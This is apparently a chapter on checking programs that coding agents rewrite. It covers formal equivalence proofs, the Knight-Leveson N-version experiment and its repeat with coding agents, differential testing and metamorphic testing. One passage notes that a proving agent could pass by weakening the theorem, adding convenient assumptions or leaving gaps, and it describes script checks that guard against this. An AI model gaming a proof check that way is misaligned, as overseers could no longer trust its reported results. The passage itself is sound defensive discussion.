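The largest program in the study was a 312-line library for the QOI image format, with four functions. R2C2 proved its reading and writing functions correct in 12.6 and 7.0 hours, respectively. The packages that Anthropic's staff migrated with agents had tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, so even the smallest was at least thirty times as long. Checking each function separately against its original would help with large programs, but only if the rewrite is divided into the same functions. Input and output also cause problems. If the C program reads a file in several steps and the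 Rust version reads it all at once, the two produce different sequences of events and the proof fails, even though users would see no difference.

### Proofs of chosen properties

Other recent work has dealt with much larger programs by proving less about each one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

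The project started with OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Each library has one or more small test programs that pass these inputs to it, and the project turned 239 of these programs into statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that the compiled test program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

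The work took a few weeks. Anthropic contrasts this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison shows how much less work it now takes to write proofs, but the seL4 team proved that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than the absence of crashes. The new proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), which also says that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

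None of the 239 proofs compares a library with a reference. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy the no-crash property. Such a proof is useful for the security of a rewrite, but an equivalence proof would have to cover the program's output.

One part of the project does have a reference program: CPython, the standard Python interpreter. Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows CPython's semantics. CPython is a large C program, so the proof needs a formal description of its behavior, which could be wrong. As a check, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 mismatches, all known edge cases.

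### What a person still has to trust

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again. The user doesn't have to read the proof or trust the agent that wrote it. This improves oversight, because the checker's kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely and stays the same from one rewrite to the next.

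The person has to make sure the agent proved the right statement. Otherwise, an agent could succeed by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient assumption or leaving a gap. Trivet accepts a proof only if it passes Lean's kernel, contains no placeholders for missing steps, uses only standard axioms, and leaves the theorem and both programs unchanged. An ordinary script can make these checks.

Writing the right theorem is usually the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specifications and models have become the bottleneck because proofs have become easier to produce. A reference program helps with the specification, because the theorem can state that the rewrite refines it. Somebody must still decide which inputs the theorem covers. R2C2 lets the user restrict them, for example to positive integers, but its proof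 does not cover inputs outside the restriction, which an attacker may supply.

The models are harder to check. R2C2's proofs assume that its model of LLVM's language and its descriptions of 49 Rust library functions are accurate. The proofs extend to the program that users run only if the compilers are also correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, recommends proving properties of the machine code directly, which removes the need to trust the compiler but requires a model of the processor. Faults can also lie in code that the model doesn't cover. *log who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a verified Lean version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime system.

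The definition of equivalence matters as much as the models. R2C2 compares only what each program exchanges with the outside world and what it returns, so it ignores internal steps and running time. Under this definition, a proof that the password check stopping at the first wrong letter is a valid refinement of the slower, safer one would be correct.

Even with accurate models and a suitable definition, a proof only rules out differences between the two programs. In the inequality *w* ≤ *r* + *d*, it shows that *d* is zero on the inputs it covers but leaves *r* unchanged. Even for a much-used program, *r* can include many faults. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, test each translation against the real interpreter, and prove theorems about it. After 4,071 functions, about 16% of the program, the work had produced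 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Where a bug gives a definite wrong answer, a rewrite would have to give the same answer to pass an equivalence proof.

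## Experiments on programs written independently from one specification

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, so testers have looked for easier ways to check outputs. One is the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written independently. In the early 1980s, supporters of this practice argued that a tester could accept the output whenever the two versions agreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, objected that this argument assumes separately written programs rarely make the same mistake, which nobody had properly tested. Two earlier research teams had relied on the assumption when judging their own programs, so they could have missed any mistake that both versions shared.

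### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson asked students in senior and graduate computer science classes to write the same program in Pascal. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, produced 27 versions. They could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other.

The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It receives up to 100 points from a radar, along with various parameters, and works in four steps:

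1. It tests 15 conditions on the points. One of them asks whether any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius.
2. It combines the conditions in pairs, using "and" or "or" as the input directs, and fills a 15-by-15 table with the results.
3. It reduces each row of the table to a single true or false value.
4. It signals a launch only if all 15 of these values are true.

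This gives 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 true-or-false results. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any result differed from the reference program's or if the version crashed.

The experimenters took some care to prevent the programs from disagreeing for reasons other than programming mistakes. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment with the same problem had exposed. They also gave every student a function that compares two numbers to six significant digits, so that small rounding differences would not count as failures.

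Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions and the reference on a million random inputs. Each input stood for an unusual event on the radar. If one occurred every ten minutes, a million would represent about twenty years of operation.

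The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or just under 1%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincident failures would occur even if the versions failed independently. To find out how many, let *p*ᵢ be the observed failure rate of version *i*. Under independence, the chance that no version fails on an input is

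*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The chance *P*₁ that exactly one version fails follows in the same way, and the chance that two or more fail is *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. The observed rates give about 126 such inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with the statistic

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

where *n* is the number of inputs and *K* the number on which two or more versions failed. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. They obtained 100.51.

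Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than independent programs would. On a million inputs, version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Version 20 also failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, another Virginia program, failed. A tester who compared versions 8 and 20 would have noticed version 8's faults only where the two gave different wrong answers.

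Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. But the version written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

### Why the programs failed together

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs. Some were slips unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. One student typed `y[i]` where the program needed `y[j]`, which caused 1,297 failures. Others were misunderstandings that several students shared. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. These comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers when the program compares only six digits.

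Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail because of it. Students also had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one checked for only one of the two angles that indicate a straight line. One program failed 231 times as a result and another only 37 times. The first failed on every input where the second did.

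About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought this might be because compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, testing improves each program but leaves the faults that are hardest to find by comparing the programs.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the coincident failures to two causes. In some cases, programmers had made equivalent logical errors because parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases, apparently unrelated errors caused failures on the same inputs. For example, three points that lie almost on a line might make one program fail in its angle calculation and another in its circle calculation. The first cause matches the difficulty function in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and the second shows that two programs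 with different faults can fail on the same hard input. The paper concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would not have reduced such failures much.

### The dispute with defenders of N-version programming

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. They included Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had proposed the method with Liming Chen in 1978, and three of his former students. About five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

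Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and expected that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although that experiment's inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. They also argued that no controlled experiment had shown that a stricter method reduces coincident failures.

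The critics pointed to a later UCLA study, in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Before the programs were accepted, the teams removed 82 faults, of which only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson gave two reasons why this did not contradict their findings. First, programs with different faults can still fail together, and the published UCLA papers contained no statistical test of whether they had. Second, the specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that shared faults are the ones that survive testing.

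Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make the same error. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which must keep working has also failed if it produces no answer. They were right about flight-control systems, but Joseph's distinction matters when a tester compares a rewrite with its reference, because the comparison misses only errors that are identical in both programs.

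A group at NASA that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later repeated the measurement on 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and it also rejected independence. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* also describes a set of 20 programs, in which only seven of the 61 distinct faults appeared in more than one program. It reports that proper testing would easily have caught most of those seven, and that the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

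The narrow claim, that a tester cannot assume separately written programs fail independently, has therefore held up. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment could justify the assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. A second or third version can still help. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs individually, but on about 0.004% when three were combined by voting. Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence of some gain but no agreement about its size.

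### The same experiment with coding agents

Cost limited the practical use of this research, because *N* independent versions cost roughly *N* times as much to write as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have reduced this cost enough for people to start experimenting again.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models in total, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. This gave 69 configurations, each of which produced one program. The agents received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers.

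Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve produced no usable program, five produced a program that crashed immediately, and four produced a program that gave a wrong answer on at least one test. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program they had written in Python.

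Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 together caused the 429 coincident failures mentioned earlier. When Ron and colleagues looked at Python, Rust and Pascal separately, they found 419 inputs with coincident failures in each language.

### One geometrical mistake in three languages

Most of these failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both test whether three points can fit in a circle of a given radius. A program must find the smallest circle that contains all three points, called the minimum enclosing circle. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

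If the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, the two circles are the same. Otherwise, the circumcircle is larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a long, flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this fault calculates that they do not.

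The mistake rarely affects the output because of how the conditions are worded. Condition 9, for example, is true if at least one set of three points does not fit in the circle. An input can have up to 100 points, so another set often really does not fit, and the faulty program still gives the right answer. A program with a fault that shows on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

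Changing the programming language could not remove the mistake, because it is an error in the geometry, which an agent can make in Pascal, Python or Rust. Ron and colleagues examined all 146 pairs in which the two programs were in different languages and both had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Changing the agent helped only a little. Among pairs of programs from the same agent system, 65% had identical failures, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems. The models may have learned the same shortcut, since Ron and colleagues list shared training data and related model families among the factors that could make the programs alike. OpenAI Codex was an exception, as none of its 11 accepted programs failed. A team that included a Codex program would have had at least one correct version, but could not have identified it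 without a reference.

### What voting gained

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The maximum fell from 10,469 to 419, and 11,844 groups never failed.

The remaining 5,452 groups did fail, and a short calculation shows that a single shared fault can explain nearly all of them. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs have the circumcircle fault and the other 30 do not. A group of three fails if it contains at least two of the 18:

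- all three have the fault: 18 × 17 × 16 / 6 = 816 groups
- exactly two have it: (18 × 17 / 2) × 30 = 4,590 groups.

Together these make 5,406 groups, or 99% of those that failed. Another pair of programs that shared a different fault would outvote each of the other 46 programs, adding 46 groups and bringing the total to exactly 5,452. The same assumption also gives the mean of 130.99 that Ron and colleagues report over all groups, if the 5,406 groups each fail on 419 inputs and the other 46 each fail on the remaining 10.

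Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Voting among three programs works well against such an outlier because the other two are usually right, but it cannot remove a fault that two of the three share.

Set beside the students' programs, the agents' programs were more reliable individually but gained less from voting:

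| Per million inputs | Students (1986) | Agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting reduced failures about seventeenfold for the student programs but only threefold for the agent programs, because more of the agent programs failed together. No more than eight of the 27 student programs ever failed on the same input, while about 18 of the 48 agent programs appear to have failed on the same 419 inputs. Knight and Leveson's measure doesn't capture this difference, because it counts an input once no matter how many programs beyond the first fail on it. The agent programs look less alike by that measure, with coincident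 failures 3.7 times as common as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the student programs in 1986. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments drew their random inputs differently and each covers a single problem.

### A question the specification left open

Some failures in the 2026 experiment were not clearly mistakes. Conditions 3 and 10 depend on whether the angle formed by three points is smaller than π − ε or larger than π + ε, where ε is a parameter. The specification's glossary allows programmers to measure the angle clockwise or counterclockwise. Both directions give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results in these programs, which compare numbers to six significant digits.

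Suppose ε is 3 and the angle measures 0.141591 in one direction. The lower limit, π − 3, is 0.141593 to six digits. The angle is smaller, so the condition is true. Measured in the other direction, the same angle is 2π − 0.141591. That value and the upper limit, π + 3, are both 6.14159 to six digits, so the program treats them as equal and the condition is false.

Both programs follow the specification. Ron and colleagues' reference measures the smaller angle, so their experiment counted the other choice as a failure. Some programs written with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. Knight and Leveson had used an earlier trial to clean up the specification, and they believed that none of the common faults in their experiment came from an ambiguity. The specification still contained an ambiguity, which only showed up with a particular combination of rounding and inputs.

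Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis of the faults supports this for the angles but not for the circles. The specification is clear that the question is whether the points can fit in a circle, and using the circumcircle to answer it is wrong. Since that mistake seems to account for nearly all the failed votes, a clearer specification would have removed only a small part of the problem, unless it had also included a warning about the geometry.

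### Larger studies of model-written programs

Two further studies from 2026 cover more problems, although the programs are smaller. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages: C, C++, Java, Python and Rust. The researchers asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and instruction, giving up to 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more, two-thirds of which covered edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

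The test for independence compares two programs at a time. If one program fails *F*₁ of *T* tests and another fails *F*₂, they would share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average by chance. For example, if one program fails two of ten tests and another fails five, they should share one failure on average. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases 71.8% did.

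This calculation treats all tests within each group as equally hard, which they are not. Some of the excess may come from tests that almost any programmer would fail, and the figures don't show how much is specific to language models. The cause matters little to a tester, because agreement is weaker evidence in either case.

Nogueira and colleagues scored each program, and each group of programs voting, by how often it passed all the tests for a problem. The average was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. This share depended mainly on the choice of models:

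| What the three programs have in common | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of instruction | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. No combination of models did better than the best model alone. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone, and the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. The study left out the largest models of its time. Among the models it included, the stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

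The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, a program had to work out which values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the arrangement of the values. Programs can therefore fail differently in tests even when their authors misunderstood the problem in the same way.

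In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write solutions to three short mathematical problems from an online programming contest, using C, C++, Java and Pascal. They requested 100 programs for each combination of settings, or up to 2,000 per model and problem. They also had a large collection of programs that people had submitted before language models were in use. They ran 5,000 tests for two of the problems and tested all 99 possible inputs for the third.

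Almeida and colleagues counted a pair of programs as failing only when both were wrong. Their measure of improvement is

*R* = (failure rate of one program) / (failure rate of a pair).

In the earlier theoretical example, where separate authors find the same inputs hard, *R* is 10. It would be 1,000 if the failures were independent. When a tester compares two equally reliable programs, at most 1/*R* of failures can stay hidden.

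Almeida and colleagues found that pairing programs can improve reliability, especially when the programs come from different sources, but that the gain depends on the problem, the language and the model's settings. They think language models give designers a cheap and useful supply of varied programs, but do not think the models have solved the problem of coincident failures.

The three studies from 2026 all found that a second program usually helps, but less than it would if the programs' errors were independent. They also suggest that using a different model for the second program works better than another attempt by the same one. Using a different language adds less, and may add nothing if the mistake lies in the method.

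### How this applies to rewrites

The programmers in all of these experiments worked from a written description. An agent with a reference program has an advantage over them. If it were unsure how to measure the angles in the interceptor problem, it could run the reference on a borderline input and follow the original programmer's choice, even if that choice was accidental.

A correct reference also exposes mistakes that a vote among agents would miss. In the 2026 experiment, nearly a third of the possible groups of three programs would have outvoted the right answer on some inputs, but comparing any of the faulty programs with the reference revealed its fault. The comparison needs enough tests, however. A tester needs about 7,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that shows on 419 inputs in a million, so the 200 acceptance tests were far too few.

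If the reference itself contains the circumcircle fault, comparing it with a rewrite that copies the fault won't reveal the problem. The person might then ask a second agent to write the program afresh from the specification, and look for differences. In the 2026 experiment, if one program had the fault, another picked at random had a 17 in 47 chance, or about 36%, of having it too. An agent that only reads the code and looks for errors might also treat the circumcircle as the right circle to use, and so miss the fault.

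Tests that an agent writes for itself have a similar weakness. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They suggest that people who write tests probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. An agent that expects the circumcircle would record the wrong answer as the expected result, and its faulty program would pass. Taking the expected results from the reference avoids this when the reference is right, but the agent still chooses the inputs, and it may not think to try a long, flat triangle.

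## Differential and metamorphic testing in practice

An agent that writes its own tests may never try the inputs on which its program fails. Differential testing reduces this risk by having a program, called a harness, generate the inputs, run the reference and the rewrite on each one, and report any disagreement. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes such a harness for C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) reports that engineers at Google use the method to compare two versions of the same program.

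### Building a comparison harness

Suppose an agent has rewritten a program that reads a file of orders and prints an invoice for each customer. The harness repeats six steps:

1. Generate a valid file of orders.
2. Run both programs on it with the same settings and a time limit.
3. Remove differences that do not matter, such as the time of printing. This is known as normalisation.
4. Compare what remains.
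5. If the outputs differ, shrink the file to the smallest one that still causes the difference.
6. Decide which program is wrong.

Most inputs should be valid, or the harness will mostly test error messages. Both invoice programs would reject a file of random characters at the first line. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of input for a C compiler, starting with random characters. Higher levels add correctly formed words, then correct grammar, then variables declared before use. At the highest level, the generated program resembles real code and prints its variables before it ends, so a wrong value shows up in the output. The lower levels still exposed some bugs, including a compiler crash on a very long line.

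A program's settings are also inputs to test. When McKeeman's team began generating compiler options at random, they found on the first test that one compiler could not compile its own header files. The choice of generator also limits what a clean run can establish, because the 3/*n* bound covers only the kinds of input the generator produces.

### What each normalisation hides

Two correct programs may print different times or list customers in a different order. If the harness reports every such difference, people are likely to stop reading the reports. But any rule that filters out harmless differences can also hide harmful ones.

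| Difference | Usual treatment | Faults this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | replace with fixed text | wrong time zone, wrong due date |
| Order of lines | sort both outputs | a sorting routine that does not work |
| Memory addresses | delete | two names for one object where there should be two objects |
| Floating-point digits | compare only the first few | rounding mistakes |
| Spacing | ignore | missing padding in a file with fixed-width columns |
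| Error messages | compare only success or failure | the right refusal for the wrong reason |

McKeeman's generated programs printed only a few significant digits of each floating-point number, because the team had no interest in rounding differences. That was reasonable for compilers, but it can hide errors that matter in accounting software. A harness that compares six significant digits treats invoices for 12,345.67 and 12,345.68 as equal.

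Narrower rules hide fewer differences between the two programs' outputs. The harness can give both programs the same fixed clock, so their dates should match exactly. It can replace memory addresses with numbers in order of first appearance, which still shows whether two addresses are the same. It can also sort only the lines whose order doesn't matter, though somebody has to decide which lines those are.

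Comparing intermediate results can also help, as in the port of the LibJS JavaScript engine, where the old and new versions ran in lockstep.

### Shrinking the input and assigning blame

A generated input that exposes a difference may be hundreds of lines long, with only a few of them relevant. McKeeman's harness shortened such inputs automatically with 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1. After each change it reran the test and kept the change only if the failure remained. It stopped after a full round in which it kept no changes. This typically reduced a C program of 500 to 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

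Shrinking can turn a valid input into an invalid one. If the harness deletes a customer's record but keeps the customer's order, the two invoice programs may produce different output for a reason unrelated to the original fault. The harness therefore has to check after every change that the input is still valid.

When outputs differ among three or more programs, the harness can go with the majority result. If there are only a reference and a rewrite, a person must decide which is right, although a crash is never the right answer. McKeeman noted that a company replacing an old compiler usually wants the new one to behave the same way, so that existing customers' programs keep working. If the person still prefers the rewrite's result, that result belongs on the list of intended differences.

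McKeeman's harness exposed new bugs every day, mostly in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison. The developers of the tested software did not welcome the reports, saying that nobody would write such code and that they had real errors to fix. A random generator also finds the same bug repeatedly until someone repairs it. These objections are weaker when an agent makes the repairs, but a person still has to decide the cases where the right answer is unclear.

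### Csmith and the bugs in C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) used differential testing on a much larger scale. Its tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. A harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the resulting executables and compares their checksums. Each checksum is a single number computed from the program's global variables.

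The comparison works only if each program has one correct result. The 1999 C standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. It also has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results. Csmith avoids some of these by leaving out features such as recursion. It also analyses each program while writing it and discards unsafe fragments, such as any that might use a pointer to a variable that no longer exists. It wraps arithmetic in functions that check for overflow before performing the operation.

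Avoiding overflow makes sense when testing compilers, because a compiler is not at fault if a program overflows. But it would be a mistake when testing a rewrite whose users depend on what the old program does on overflow. A generator that avoids overflow would miss the difference between the C averaging function and its Python version at inputs of two billion.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of GCC miscompiled a comparison of 1 and 255, so the compiled program treated 1 as greater.

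One of the 11 was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Csmith found wrong-code bugs there too, but only in parts the proof did not cover. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of those parts. Csmith ran on the next development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs.

### Do independent programs share errors?

Comparing programs cannot expose an error they all share, and experiments on N-version programming suggest that shared errors are common. Compilers have been an exception. Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, wrote that in about three years of testing and 300 bug reports, the team had never seen two independent compilers give the same wrong result.

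Regehr's explanation is that most of these bugs are deep inside the optimiser, the part that makes code faster. Each compiler's optimiser works on its own internal language, so the programmers are solving different problems. In the Knight-Leveson experiment, more of the difficulty lay in the specification, which every programmer had to interpret. Regehr also pointed out that Csmith did not test some tricky and rarely used parts of C, where compilers might well share errors.

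In *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, Regehr suggested using this independence in a tool that checks that one compiler's unoptimised code is equivalent to another compiler's optimised code. This would rule out most compiler bugs without a formal description of the source language.

The results for certificate checking are less reassuring. When a browser connects to a secure website, the site sends a certificate, a signed file used to prove the site's identity. The browser must check the signature, the dates and many other conditions. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) compared eight software libraries that perform these checks.

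Brubaker and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet, split them into parts and recombined the parts at random. These "frankencerts" had the correct format but often broke the rules on content. The researchers wanted such certificates in their tests because an attacker can send them too. With 8,127,600 frankencerts, they found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement between the programs they tested, which they traced to 15 causes. For example, the MatrixSSL library accepted an old type of certificate as proof that its owner could issue new ones, so anyone with a valid certificate of that type could have impersonated any website. The real certificates in the collection would not have exposed most of the 15 causes.

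Brubaker and colleagues also compared the reasons some of the programs gave for refusing a certificate. When a certificate had expired and also came from an untrusted issuer, the NSS library reported only the expiry. Users often ignore that warning, because it usually means an administrator forgot to renew the certificate. A harness that compared only acceptance and refusal would have missed this omission.

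But several libraries made the same mistakes. Four of the eight accepted a certificate that its owner was not authorized to use for identifying a server. Comparing any two of those four would not have revealed this error. Without the two Java libraries, a majority vote would have accepted the certificate by four to two.

This result is compatible with Regehr's observation. The certificate faults were mostly missing or incorrect checks of rules in a long and complicated standard, and two programmers can easily overlook the same rule. Programmers writing compiler optimisers have fewer chances to make the same omission. A port has little of the internal variety that Regehr credits, so it is likely to lack the same checks as the original.

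### Metamorphic relations

A tester can look for shared errors by comparing one program's outputs on related inputs. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed generating new tests from existing ones, even when the existing tests have exposed no errors. They noted that the technique works without a test oracle. It does need a metamorphic relation, a rule that connects the program's outputs on related inputs.

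The sine of an angle *x* equals the sine of 180° − *x*. Suppose a program returns 0.8415 for 57.3° and 0.8402 for 122.7°. The two results should be equal, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true value.

The averaging function has a similar relation. Subtracting the same number *k* from both inputs should lower the average by *k*:

average(*a* − *k*, *b* − *k*) = average(*a*, *b*) − *k*

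For *a* = *b* = 2,000,000,000 and *k* = 1,000,000,000, the C function on a typical machine returns −147,483,648 for the original inputs. By the relation, it should return −1,147,483,648 for the reduced ones, but it returns 1,000,000,000. The release build of the Rust version fails in the same way, even though its outputs match those of the C function.

A relation can miss a fault. Swapping *a* and *b* should not change the average, but this relation also holds for the faulty function. A relation can also raise false alarms. For *a* = −3 and *b* = 0, the C function returns −1. Adding 2 to both inputs should therefore give 1, but the function returns 0 because C discards the fraction. The tester can avoid this by restricting the relation to non-negative inputs.

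A metamorphic relation would also have exposed the circumcircle mistake in the experiment with coding agents, even to a tester who didn't know the correct formula. Any circle that contains three points also contains the triangle between them, so moving one of the points into the triangle cannot make the smallest enclosing circle larger. Suppose the given radius is 20 and the points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). The faulty program calculates a radius of 13 and reports that the points fit. If the third point moves inside the triangle to (5, 0.5), the program calculates about 25 and reports that the points no longer fit, violating the relation.

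However, the tester has to think of the relations, and metamorphic testing detects only violations of those, so a program can satisfy them and still be wrong. For example, a function that always returned its first argument would satisfy the subtraction rule, though it would fail the swapping rule. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, give this limitation as a reason why metamorphic testing cannot fully validate a rewrite.

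### Equivalence modulo inputs

Compilers have a metamorphic relation that takes little effort to use. In 2014, Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, defined two programs *P* and *Q* as equivalent modulo a set of inputs *I* if

*Q*(*i*) = *P*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*.

The programs may behave differently on other inputs. Their tool, Orion, creates such pairs as follows:

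1. Run a program on the chosen inputs and record which lines execute.
2. Delete some of the lines that did not execute.
3. Compile the shortened program and run it on the same inputs.
4. Report a bug if the output has changed.

The deleted lines had no effect on these runs, so a correctly compiled program must produce the same output on the same inputs with or without them. But the inputs are not available at compile time, and the compiler may optimise the shorter program differently.

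One program in GCC's test suite passes values to a function that aborts the program if any value is wrong. All the values are right, so the abort calls never run. When Orion deleted some of these calls, the function became small enough for the Clang compiler to copy it into the code that called it. Two optimisations then interacted badly, and Clang produced wrong code. The original program had compiled correctly with every compiler Le and colleagues tried.

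In eleven months, developers confirmed 147 of the bugs that Le and colleagues reported in GCC and LLVM. Of these, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, 33 made it crash, and 19 made it hang or run very slowly. Developers had already fixed many bugs that Csmith had found in both compilers. Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, needed only about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for Csmith, but most of the programs it altered came from Csmith.

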